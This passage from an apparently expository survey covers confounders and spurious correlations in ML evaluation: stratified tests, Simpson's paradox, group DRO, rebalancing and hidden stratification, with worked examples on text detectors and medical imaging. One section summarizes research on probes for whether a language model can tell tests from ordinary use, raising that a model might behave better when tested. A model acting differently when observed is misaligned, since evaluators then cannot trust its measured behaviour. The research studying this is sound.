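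One remedy for overcorrection is to include the label in the regression. Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, predicts each feature from the label and the attribute together, then subtracts only the attribute's contribution. The marker is equally common in long and short texts by the same kind of author, so that contribution is zero and the method would leave the marker unchanged. The method can adjust new examples without their labels because it reuses the attribute's coefficient from the training data. This assumes that the attribute affects the features in the same way in the training data and the new examples.

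Chaibub Neto tested the correction on handwritten digits whose color was associated with the label, applying it to the features in a neural network's last hidden layer. The corrected classifiers stayed accurate when the association between color and label changed in the test data. When it did not change, they did worse than uncorrected ones, because color helped predict the label. These classifiers were linear. A decision tree could still pick up the attribute from corrected features, because the estimated coefficient is rarely exactly zero in a finite sample and even a tiny shift can reveal the attribute.

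### Choosing a test

The tests differ in what they can show and in how much access they require. Someone who has only a detector's scores can run the two confounder tests or shuffle the test labels within strata. The other tests require retraining.

| Test | Question | What it needs | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted permutation | Do scores track the label when the attribute is fixed? | An attribute divided into strata; retraining for each shuffle in the full version | A small *p*-value means there is a signal besides the attribute |
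| Full confounder test | Do scores track the label when the attribute is fixed? | Scores, labels, attribute values, and a good model of the label given the attribute | A small *p*-value means there is a signal besides the attribute |
| Partial confounder test | Do scores track the attribute when the label is fixed? | Scores, labels, attribute values, and a good model of the attribute given the label | A small *p*-value means the scores depend on the attribute beyond its link with the label |
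| Shortcut testing | Do error rates change when the model encodes the attribute more or less strongly? | Control over training, and many trained networks | Unfairness that rises with encoding points to a shortcut |
| Shuffled-feature check | Has regression leaked the attribute into the features? | The original features, and retraining after shuffling and regression | A score above chance means there is a leak |

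## When the attribute is a cause, a consequence or part of the answer

An analyst who finds a lower score within strata often concludes that the predictor relies on an attribute it should not use. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The predictor ranks pairs from the same stratum less well than pairs from the whole collection, by more than chance would explain.
2. Among examples with the same label, its scores vary with the attribute.
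3. They vary because the predictor responds to the attribute itself, not because a genuine sign of the label varies with it.
4. Using the attribute is a wrong way to predict this label.

For AUROC, the second premise follows from the first. If machine texts had the same distribution of scores at every length, and human texts did too, a random machine text would be equally likely to outscore a random human one whether or not their lengths matched. The pooled and within-stratum AUROCs would then be equal, so a real drop means that scores vary with length. But scores can also vary with length without a drop. When machines wrote half the texts of each length, the detector that used length and the marker scored higher within strata than on the whole collection.

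The third premise can easily be false. Suppose a disease affects 80% of 1,000 old patients and 20% of 1,000 young ones, and tends to be more advanced in the old. A lesion is visible in 90% of the sick old patients, 50% of the sick young ones and 10% of healthy people of any age. A detector that looks only for the lesion has an AUROC of 0.90 among the old and 0.70 among the young, an average of 0.80, but its pooled AUROC is 0.86. The pooled figure is higher, even though the detector never uses age, because most sick patients are old and the lesion is visible more often in them.

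A model's internal features can mislead in the same way. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that these features may reveal a patient's group only because symptoms or disease rates differ between groups.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what the predictor is for and why the attribute and the label are associated, so no test on the scores can establish it.

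### Five reasons for the association

In these diagrams, an arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

| Role of the attribute | Diagram | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It causes both inputs and label | inputs ← attribute → label | A molecule's size affects its structural formula and its solubility |
| Selection ties it to the label | attribute → inclusion in the dataset ← label | One hospital contributes mostly sick patients, another mostly healthy ones |
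| It lies on the path from label to inputs | label → attribute → inputs | Machines write at length, and length shapes the text |
| It is a side effect of the label | label → attribute ← other cause → inputs | A fracture leads a doctor to order an urgent X-ray |
| It is part of what the label means | label = attribute + other conditions | A summary has to be shorter than the original |

Ethanol mixes with water in any proportion, but octanol, an alcohol with six more carbon atoms, barely dissolves. So fixing the number of atoms when predicting solubility removes a real influence on the label. The remaining score measures how well the model captures other influences, such as electrically charged groups. A chemist can use that score to check whether the model has learned more than atom counting, but should let the model use size when the goal is to pick soluble compounds from a mixed library.

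A common cause can also create an unwanted association. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts whether readers will mark a product review as helpful. Books may get more positive reviews than other products, and book buyers may also mark more reviews as helpful. Positive wording would then predict helpfulness even if readers did not care about tone. Comparing reviews of the same type of product removes this association.

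The case for holding the attribute fixed is clearest when selection links it to the label. *When More is Less* (2023) shows that combining data from hospitals with different disease rates can create such a link, so that a model can predict disease by recognizing the hospital. If selection depends only on hospital and label, it changes how many sick and healthy patients each hospital contributes, but not the characteristics of either group within a hospital. The AUROC within a hospital therefore also holds for that hospital's unselected patients, although the base rate does not. Recruitment by symptoms is more complicated because it also changes which infected people take part.

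Balancing the training data works well when the association comes from selection alone. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, trained networks to tell small handwritten digits from large ones. They covered the top of each image with red or blue noise, and the color predicted most of the training labels. On test images where color and label were unrelated, accuracy was 72% overall and 38% for the worst combination of label and color. Training on data with no association between color and label raised these figures to 88% and 84%. In *When More is Less*, which used real hospital data, balancing disease rates between hospitals often helped, but not always.

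When machine-written texts are longer because machines write at length, length is a real effect of the label, and holding it constant removes part of what distinguishes machine writing from human writing. Whether to do so depends on the texts the detector will classify. A teacher who sets a 500-word essay will get about 500 words from everyone, so the relevant score is the one at a fixed length. A website that receives texts of any length may have good reason to count length as evidence.

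In the New York hip study, one of the matched variables was whether the doctor had marked the X-ray order as a priority. A fracture makes a priority order more likely, so the order's priority is a consequence of the label. Matching on it removes the doctor's suspicion from the comparison. This is usually desirable because a model that only detects the doctor's suspicion gives the doctor no new information.

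If the attribute is part of the label's meaning, holding it constant removes part of the task. For example, a model that scores summaries should give a low score to a "summary" as long as the original. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make a similar distinction for words. Punctuation in a review may be irrelevant to the label, but even an ideal reader needs negation words to get the label right. "He is not asleep" contradicts "He is asleep", but it does not contradict "He is running". A model makes a mistake if it treats every "not" as a sign of contradiction or if it ignores the word.

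A stratified test handles negation better than requiring the model to ignore it. When every sentence pair contains "not", the word's presence alone cannot distinguish one answer from another, but a model can still use the word together with the rest of the sentence. Training the model to give the same answer with and without "not" would remove some of the meaning.

Researchers disagree about how far to take this kind of balancing. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes a strict standard in language research, under which no single input feature should predict the label. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations, while too much discards meaningful signal.

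### Stratifying on a consequence of two things

Holding a consequence of the label constant can also create an association. Doctors order urgent X-rays for fractures and for other reasons, such as a serious wound. Among patients with urgent orders, those without a fracture usually have another reason for the order. In this group, a wound is therefore evidence against a fracture, even if wounds and fractures are unrelated among patients in general.

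Text length can have the same effect. Take a new collection of 1,000 machine texts and 1,000 human texts, with half of each about law and half about sport. Topic reveals nothing about the author. But suppose that both machine authorship and legal topics make texts longer:

| Author | Share of law texts that are long | Share of sport texts that are long |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 90% | 50% |
| Human | 50% | 10% |

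Among the long texts, 36% of the machine-written ones and 17% of the human-written ones are about sport. Among the short texts, the shares are 83% and 64%. A detector that labels every text about sport "machine" has an AUROC of about 0.60 within each length, but 0.50 when the two lengths are pooled.

A score above chance within strata therefore does not prove that a detector recognizes machine prose. Topic helps to guess the author once the length is known, but only because both affect length. Machine texts in this collection are no more likely than human texts to be about sport. Stratifying by topic as well as length would bring this detector's score back to 0.50. In practice, an analyst may not know what else affects the attribute.

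The same problem can arise inside the inputs even when the label and the attribute are balanced. In another experiment by Schrouff and colleagues, the noise had one color if either the label or the attribute was 1, and the other color if both were 0. The second color therefore always meant a label of 0, although the label and the attribute were independent. The network was 90% accurate on data with this link between color and label. On test images without it, accuracy was 67% overall and 0% in the worst group.

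### When the strata and the whole collection disagree

In Simpson's paradox, a trend that appears in every stratum disappears or reverses in the combined data. Suppose a detector ranks long texts above short ones but wrongly treats the stock phrase as a sign of human writing. Its AUROC is 0.30 within each length, which is worse than guessing, but its pooled AUROC is 0.32 × 0.30 + 0.68 × 0.941, or 0.74.

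The best-known example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. In *FairTest*, Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues (2015) reanalyzed these data with a tool that searches for unfair associations in software decisions. They tested it on half of a dataset of 4,425 applicants to six departments.

| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 51 of 60 (85%) | 269 of 430 (63%) |
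| B | 7 of 10 (70%) | 176 of 269 (65%) |
| C to F | 237 of 840 (28%) | 178 of 604 (29%) |
| All | 295 of 910 (32%) | 623 of 1,303 (48%) |

Overall, the university admitted a much smaller share of the women than of the men, but the only department with a statistically significant difference was A, which admitted a larger share of the women. The difference between the sexes was not significant after adjustment for department (*p* = 0.80). Departments C to F were much harder to get into, and 92% of the women applied there, compared with 46% of the men.

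We cannot tell from the table alone whether the departmental figures are right and the totals wrong. Suppose the same counts came from a hospital, where the women are patients who took a drug, the men are patients who did not, admission is recovery, and the departments are levels of blood pressure. If doctors measured blood pressure before treatment, they gave the drug mostly to patients with a poor outlook, so it is fairer to compare patients within each level, and the drug looks harmless. If they measured it afterward, the drug may have reduced patients' chances of recovery by changing their blood pressure, and stratifying would hide that harm.

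Applicants' sex may influence their choice of department but cannot result from it. The departmental figures are therefore evidence about whether departments treated men and women differently, while the totals also reflect whatever led women to apply to the more selective departments. Even the departmental comparison could mislead if the choice of department also depended on ability. For example, if the women who applied to department A were unusually well qualified, their 85% admission rate would not show that the department favored women.

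### Unequal scores from the best possible predictor

A predictor can do well in one stratum and poorly in another without being at fault, though some analysts look for this pattern and blame the predictor. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows this by analyzing the best possible predictor, which gives each example its true probability of a positive label based on the available features.

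Suppose that, based on their features, half of the long texts have a 90% chance of being machine-written and the other half have a 10% chance. Short texts contain less evidence, so the chances are 60% for one half and 40% for the other. A detector that reports exactly these chances has an AUROC of 0.90 on long texts and 0.60 on short ones, and no detector using the same features can achieve a higher AUROC on either group.

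Equal scores are also inconclusive. A poor detector that reached only 0.60 on the long texts would score the same at both lengths, even though it missed much of the available evidence. The detector that combines length and the marker has the same accuracy and AUROC in both strata of the original collection, but it depends heavily on length.

Pfohl and colleagues classify the cases by what differs between subgroups and work out which variable an evaluation must hold constant for the gap to disappear.

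| Case | What differs between subgroups | What stays the same | What to control for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each set of features is | The chance of a positive label, given the features | The features |
| Label shift | The base rate | The features of examples with the same label | The label, if the predictor does not use the subgroup |
| Outcome shift | The chance of a positive label, given the features | How common each set of features is | The predicted risk, if the predictor is the best one that uses the subgroup |
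| Presentation shift | The features of examples with the same label | The base rate | The predicted risk, under the same condition |

The example with long and short texts is a covariate shift. To control for the features, the analyst weights the whole collection so that its features have the same distribution as in the short texts. The best detector would then have an AUROC of 0.60 on the weighted collection too, so the features explain its lower score on short texts. In general, each example's weight is proportional to its probability of belonging to the subgroup, given the control variable.

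Pfohl and colleagues tried this on US census data, where models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 or had public health insurance. Differences in features explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups in the income task than in the insurance task. Consistent with this, adding race and ethnicity to the inputs helped nearly every group in the insurance task but made less difference in the income task.

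Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge a serious weakness in the control. Under covariate shift, any predictor that does not use the subgroup passes when the analyst controls for the features, however poor its predictions are. Such a predictor may have learned too little about the kinds of examples that are common in one subgroup, and after weighting, the analyst would attribute the resulting gap to the features. If the sample is biased, neither the plain comparison nor the controlled one is reliable without an assumption about how selection worked.

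*ICON²* (Sudhakar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) evaluates an object detector on driving scenes from New York City. The detector's average precision for cars was 53.2 in high-income areas and 48.7 in low-income areas. For pedestrians, it was higher in low-income areas, at 38.6 compared with 29.7. Images from low-income areas contained a larger share of small cars, which are harder to detect. The method ranks such explanations by how large a gap each could produce, then compares areas while holding the top-ranked one fixed. Size ranked first for cars, and how much of the person was hidden from view ranked first for pedestrians.

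### Whether a lasting association is a fair clue

Suppose machines write longer texts than people do, and will continue to wherever people use the detector. Researchers disagree about whether relying on length is then a fault. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) defines a spurious feature as one that adds information about the label during training but not during deployment. By that definition, length is not spurious here, so relying on it is not a shortcut.

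Many researchers reason in a similar way, but not all. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and recorded why each considered a correlation bad. Some papers gave more than one reason:

- 44% said that it would not generalize to new data.
- 36% said that it was irrelevant to the task.
- 28% said that it was harmful.
- 18% said that a person would not use it.
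- 4% relied on the statistical definition, by which a spurious correlation is one that is not causal.

A lasting association can be useful for prediction even if it is not causal. In Bell and Wang's example, the brightness of the night can help to predict the tide because both depend on the phase of the moon, although neither causes the other. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) notes, citing earlier research, that models restricted to known causes may lose accuracy. Task difficulty is similarly useful for deciding where to allocate computing time, even though it does not show how a particular run is going.

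Ignoring the attribute can also be unfair to individuals. In the invented collection, 70% of the texts with the stock phrase are machine-written, but only 37% of the short ones are. A detector that ignored length would assign a 70% chance to every text with the phrase, which would overstate the evidence against people who use it in short texts.

Forcing the detector to flag long and short texts equally often would cause more errors. Machines wrote 80% of the long texts and 20% of the short ones, so even a perfect detector would flag long texts more often. Parikh and colleagues cite a bound which implies that, under this requirement, the error rates for long and short texts would add up to at least 60 percentage points, so the detector would misclassify at least 30% of all texts.

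Parikh and colleagues found a similar loss of performance on real data. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, they removed demographic information from a model's internal features so that the features had the same distribution in every group. AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.79, and the gap in error rates between groups grew from 0.28 to 0.40. Requiring the same distribution only among people with the same label worked better, with an AUROC of 0.86 and a gap of 0.08. But if a disease is more severe in one group, this version can force the model to represent patients with different severity as if they were alike.

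The strongest argument on the other side is that even a permanent association can lead to harmful errors for people who are exceptions to it. The length rule wrongly accuses every person who wrote a long text, however stable the association is. Bell and Wang describe a real case in abusive language detection. Online abuse often targets minorities, so mentions of these groups are a lasting sign of abuse. Detectors that use this sign have rated neutral words such as "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic, which can lead to the removal of harmless posts.

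It is also hard to know whether an association will last. If people learn that a detector treats longer texts as more likely to be machine-written, they can pass off machine writing as their own by asking for a shorter text. Tanaka and colleagues show that a model can depend heavily on something irrelevant without ordinary tests revealing it. Their models predict which of two optimization algorithms will do better on a problem. The algorithms use only the order of the candidate solutions' values, so stretching the values without changing their order cannot affect the result. But stretching them reduced the model's R² (the share of variance explained) from 0.85 to 0.23.

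A model limited to features that stretching does not change had an R² of 0.45 in both tests. It would be the better choice if stretched problems were likely in use, but the worse one if all future problems resembled the originals. Keeping the other features and adding stretched problems to the training data improved predictions on stretched problems but lowered R² on the originals by up to 0.31.

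Another objection, which applies even if the association is certain to last, is that a teacher may count the same evidence twice. The teacher can already see how long an essay is, and may treat its length as suspicious when the detector's score already includes length. The teacher needs either a score that reflects only the writing or a statement that the score includes length.

A lasting association between length and authorship can justify using length to predict who wrote a text, provided that the errors on unusual texts are acceptable. But it doesn't show that the detector recognizes machine writing, because a program that only counted words would benefit just as much.

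## What research on spurious correlations adds

In the invented collection, a program that only counts words is right about every long machine text and every short human text, and wrong about all the others. Researchers who study spurious correlations look for this pattern by dividing the data into one group for each combination of label and attribute, so the collection's two strata become four groups.

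| Group | Texts | Length only | Marker only | Length and marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, machine | 800 | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Long, human | 200 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Short, machine | 200 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Short, human | 800 | 100% | 70% | 100% |

The last column uses the single cut-off that gives the highest overall accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the predictor does worst. It is 70% for the marker detector and 0% for both the length rule and the detector with both clues.

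A stratum contains both labels, so an analyst can measure how often a machine text in it scores higher than a human text. This comparison is impossible within a group, which contains only one label, so the analyst measures accuracy instead, the share of examples that the predictor classifies correctly. Averaging the accuracies of the two groups in a stratum gives that stratum's balanced accuracy.

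With two labels, a rule that uses only the attribute cannot have a worst-group accuracy above 50%. Such a rule treats all long texts alike. If it labels a share *p* of them "machine" at random, it correctly labels a share *p* of the long machine texts and 1 − *p* of the long human texts, and the smaller of these shares cannot exceed one half. A worst-group accuracy clearly above 50% is therefore evidence that the predictor uses another signal, as is a within-stratum AUROC above 0.5.

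A low worst-group accuracy is harder to interpret, since a poorly chosen cut-off can cause it. The detector with both clues has an AUROC of 0.70 within each length, but its accuracy is 0% in two groups because its cut-off suits neither length. Anyone who will act on the detector's decisions needs to know about these failures, though the AUROC shows that better decisions are possible.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

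This research has relied mainly on two image collections, Waterbirds and CelebA. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built Waterbirds for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds, so they could choose how often each kind of bird appeared over water. They also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with hair color as the label and gender as the attribute. The rounded shares in the table are from *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024).

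| Waterbirds group | Share of 4,795 training images | CelebA group | Share of 162,770 training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% | Dark-haired woman | 44% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | Dark-haired man | 41% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | Blond woman | 14% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% (56 images) | Blond man | 1% (1,387 images) |

The background alone predicts 95% of the Waterbirds labels. An ordinarily trained network did only slightly better, averaging 97.3% accuracy on test images with the same proportions. Its accuracy in its worst group was 60.0%, so it had learned something about the birds but still made many mistakes when the background was misleading.

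CelebA poses a different problem, although papers often report the two side by side. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so "dark" is the better guess for both, and gender alone cannot improve on always answering "dark", which is right 85% of the time. The ordinary network had an average accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. If the worst group was the blond men, as seems likely, its low accuracy may be partly due to the rarity of blond hair. Comparing blond men with blond women would help to separate the effect of gender from the effect of rarity.

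### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples, so each group counts in proportion to its size. In the invented collection, the two groups that contradict the length rule make up only 20% of the texts. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the loss of the worst group instead. If *L<sub>g</sub>* is the average loss in group *g*, *n<sub>g</sub>* is the size of that group and *n* is the size of the collection, the two quantities to minimize are

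ordinary training: sum over groups of (*n<sub>g</sub>* / *n*) × *L<sub>g</sub>*

group DRO: the largest *L<sub>g</sub>* of any group.

A detector trained by group DRO with only length and the marker as clues would stop using length. Any weight on length helps two groups and hurts the other two, so the worst group does best when that weight is zero. All four groups then have an accuracy of 70%, and overall accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. This is a real loss if the association between length and authorship lasts.

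Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but not for new ones. Large networks can memorize their training images and classify them all correctly, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves no worst group to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to prevent memorization, for example by stopping training early. Their third benchmark, MultiNLI, consists of sentence pairs that may agree, contradict each other or do neither, and its attribute is the presence of a negation word. Each cell gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy.

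| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3%, 60.0% | 94.8%, 41.1% | 82.5%, 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 97.4%, 76.9% | 94.7%, 41.1% | 82.0%, 66.4% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8%, 6.7% | 94.6%, 25.0% | 82.8%, 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2%, 86.0% | 91.8%, 88.3% | 81.4%, 77.7% |

Early stopping made the ordinary Waterbirds network behave almost like a rule that looks only at the background, but it had the opposite effect with group DRO. In a Waterbirds network trained by group DRO with a strong penalty on large weights, accuracy still fell by 15.4 points from training to test images in the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, also note that group DRO can overfit small groups.

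Rebalancing is a simpler method in which the analyst samples or weights the training examples so that all groups count equally and length no longer predicts the label. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that rebalancing could compete with more elaborate methods. They also point out that labeling the attribute for every example is expensive.

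Retraining only the last layer takes fewer resources. The analyst trains a network in the ordinary way, freezes everything except its final layer, and refits that layer on a small dataset with groups of equal size. This method is called deep feature reweighting. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group* (2023) describes the hypothesis behind it, that an ordinary network already has features for both the bird and the background, but its last layer gives the background too much weight. If an easy attribute kept a particular network from learning the intended feature at all, a new last layer cannot supply that feature.

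Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, evaluated 22 methods with the same type of network that Sagawa and colleagues used for images. The highest worst-group accuracies were 87.0% on Waterbirds and 87.8% on CelebA, about the same as group DRO reached in 2019, although the two studies tuned their networks differently. Across all the benchmarks, the methods that were both accurate and consistent included group DRO, two forms of rebalancing, and CRT, which retrains the classifier on top of a trained network.

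### What the benchmarks measure

A classifier can have a gap between its average and worst-group accuracy without relying on spurious correlations, although some papers, including *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers* (2024), treat that gap as a measure of such reliance. The lesion detector never used age, yet its accuracy was 86% on average and 50% for the sick young patients, whose lesions were less often visible.

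Bell and colleagues found something similar with a benchmark of real images. The task is to classify a picture as showing an animal or a plant, and the attribute is whether the picture comes from Asia or Europe. A simple classifier trained to recognize the region did no better than chance, so the networks could hardly have used region as a shortcut. But an ordinary network's accuracy still varied between the groups, with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 12.7 points on Waterbirds.

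They also found that benchmarks disagree about which methods work. In results published earlier by other researchers, deep feature reweighting was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. Bell and colleagues therefore proposed three requirements for a benchmark:

- Ordinary training should produce unequal accuracy across groups.
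- Different methods should produce different worst-group accuracies.
- The benchmark should rank methods in much the same way as other benchmarks where the spurious correlation causes a similar amount of difficulty.

To measure that difficulty, they compared an ordinary network with one trained on reweighted groups. Their statistic *K* is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability that the reweighted network assigns to the correct labels in the worst group divided by the probability that the ordinary network assigns to them. A high *K* means that discouraging the shortcut helps. *K* was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.15 for MultiNLI, where reweighting did not help.

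By these standards, Waterbirds and CelebA are among the better benchmarks, while MultiNLI fails the third requirement and ImageNetBG, a benchmark of image backgrounds, fails all three. This offers limited reassurance about Waterbirds and CelebA, because *K* and the other two requirements all rely on accuracy within groups that someone defined in advance. Bell and colleagues also object to CelebA because its annotators assigned each person one of two genders from a photograph, and think that researchers should stop using it as a benchmark.

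### Testing whether reliance has fallen

A more direct test reverses the association between attribute and label. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) did this for ten training setups on three datasets. The confounding attribute was line thickness in handwritten digits, the patient's sex in chest X-rays, and an artificial noise pattern in retinal scans. In the training data, 95% of the images came from the two groups where attribute and label matched, while in the inverted test set 95% came from the other two groups.

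The researchers also tried to predict the attribute from the networks' internal features. Each network reduced an image to four numbers, two for the diagnosis and two for the attribute. For each test image, a classifier predicted the attribute from the 30 images with the most similar diagnosis numbers. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the diagnosis numbers revealed nothing about the attribute.

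Besides rebalancing, the study tested ways to make the two pairs of numbers statistically independent. One penalizes their distance correlation, which detects both straight-line and curved relationships, and another penalizes an estimate of their mutual information. Each cell gives the AUROC on the inverted test set, then how accurately the attribute could be read.

| Training | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
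|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.88, 80% | 0.46, 85% | 0.74, 84% |
| Rebalancing | 0.97, 84% | 0.84, 67% | 0.90, 80% |
| Distance correlation | 0.92, 64% | 0.49, 76% | 0.88, 77% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98, 52% | 0.85, 54% | 0.98, 55% |
| Mutual information | 0.98, 48% | 0.85, 52% | 0.97, 53% |

On the chest X-rays, the ordinary network's AUROC fell from 0.79 on a balanced test set to 0.46 on the inverted one. With rebalancing, it fell only from 0.88 to 0.84. The smaller drop is better evidence of reduced reliance on the confounding attribute than the higher score on the inverted set, which could also come from recognizing the disease better.

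The two tests of reliance give different results for rebalancing. On the digits, rebalancing nearly eliminated the loss of AUROC on the inverted test, but line thickness became slightly easier to read from the features. Brown and colleagues also found that networks can encode an attribute without using it, so the inverted test deserves more weight here.

Rebalancing therefore remained hard to beat in 2026 when the attribute was known, at least on the digits and the chest X-rays. Combining it with distance correlation gave a clear further gain only on the retinal scans. Mutual information did about as well as the combination but took much longer to train (52 minutes on the chest X-rays, compared with 3). How much any method helped also depended on the strength of the association. On the digits, no method helped substantially until more than 85% of the training images with one attribute value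 had the matching label.

All ten setups addressed a single attribute. The researchers cite earlier work on detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays, which suggests that a model may switch to another shortcut when one is no longer available.

### Fixing length while format varies

A language model that recognizes when someone is testing it might behave better during tests than in ordinary use. Researchers have studied whether models can tell the difference by training probes on their internal activations to distinguish test prompts from ordinary requests. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, suspected that these probes detect only the typical format of benchmark questions.

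Prompt length was another possible shortcut. The median length was 248 characters for the benchmark questions and 113 for the user requests. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and matched those in each range with the same number of user requests, which gave 1,076 prompts of each kind. A probe trained on these prompts could not succeed by using length.

The benchmark questions still differed from the requests in format, since many were multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. To separate format from purpose, Devbunova added two groups of prompts. The first was opening lines from MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning, which look like ordinary conversation. The second was user requests that a language model had rewritten as benchmark-style questions. The probes were logistic regressions on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows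 how often probes at one layer classified each kind of prompt as a test.

| Prompts | Purpose | Probe trained on the usual two groups | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

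The usual probe makes the same pattern of mistakes as the length rule, but it relies on format instead of length. It classifies nearly every prompt correctly in two groups and incorrectly in the other two. Other layers gave similar results. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without changing their format had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than formal language.

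A check within length strata would not have revealed this. In the two training groups, format separates tests from requests at every length, so the probe would have had a nearly perfect AUROC in each stratum.

Devbunova concludes that the probe trained on all four groups learned to recognize the purpose of a prompt, but the evidence for this is weaker. Both groups of ordinary prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of user requests, and both groups of test prompts came from other datasets, so the probe could have learned to recognize ShareGPT's subject matter. Length may also have become a clue again, because the matching covered only the original two groups and the conversational test prompts were shorter. When Devbunova applied the new probe to 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, it classified none of them as tests.

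### Attributes that nobody recorded

Stratifying the data, defining groups and rebalancing the dataset all require a recorded value of the attribute for each example. They can therefore address a suspected confounder such as format, but not an attribute that nobody thought of. Coppock and colleagues faced this problem with their COVID-19 recordings, where they could not tell whether unmeasured confounders explained the remaining signal.

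Sometimes the information needed to detect a confound is available but nobody checks it. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* describes a collection of eye photographs pooled from several sources, where the source almost completely determined the diagnosis. Cross-validated accuracy, recall for each class, tables of errors and maps of the networks' attention all failed to reveal the problem. A table of sources against diagnoses would have revealed it before training. Stratifying or computing worst-group accuracy would not have helped much, because most sources contained almost only one diagnosis. After the researchers rebuilt the dataset, the apparent advantage of one type of network over the others disappeared.

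If nobody has recorded the attribute, someone has to discover it before they can stratify by it. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, use the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognized subsets within a class on which a model may do much worse. They tried three ways of finding these subsets: labeling more subclasses in advance, having an expert look for patterns in the model's errors, and having an algorithm cluster the examples.

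The second approach exposed a shortcut in a model that detects pneumothorax, air that has leaked around a lung. The model was trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that the cases it missed often lacked a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist labeled the drains in the test set and found that 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

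The model was therefore least reliable for the patients who most needed it, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, while patients who already have a drain have little need of a detector. If most of the X-rays without a pneumothorax also lacked a drain, as seems likely, 0.77 is close to the AUROC that testing only on X-rays without a drain would have given.

Labeling subclasses in advance also revealed weaknesses that no obvious shortcut explained. The Adelaide hip fracture model, which had kept its high score after matching, detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, of which there were just 38. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays, a model's AUROC for detecting abnormalities was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Degenerative joint disease is harder to see, and the original labels often missed it. A low score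 on a hidden subset is therefore a reason to look for a shortcut, but it does not prove that there is one.

For the automatic approach, the researchers clustered test images of the same class by the model's internal features and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. In the pneumothorax data, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. An expert shown both clusters would probably have noticed the difference. But the clusters did not separate the subclasses in the bone and joint X-rays, where degenerative disease made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other.

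### Searching for subsets where better models do worse

Models that are more accurate on data like their training data are usually also more accurate in a new setting, such as another hospital. Some researchers took this as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the average over the new setting concealed large subsets where the opposite was true. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, they compare many models to search for these subsets.

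Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the original data.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out examples from the original setting.
3. Record which examples from the new setting each model classifies correctly.
4. Choose a subset size, and search for the subset of that size on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with accuracy in the original setting.
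5. Check the correlation with models that played no part in the search.

The table shows the largest subsets they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Task | Models | Examples in the new setting | Size of the subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any finding in a chest X-ray | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
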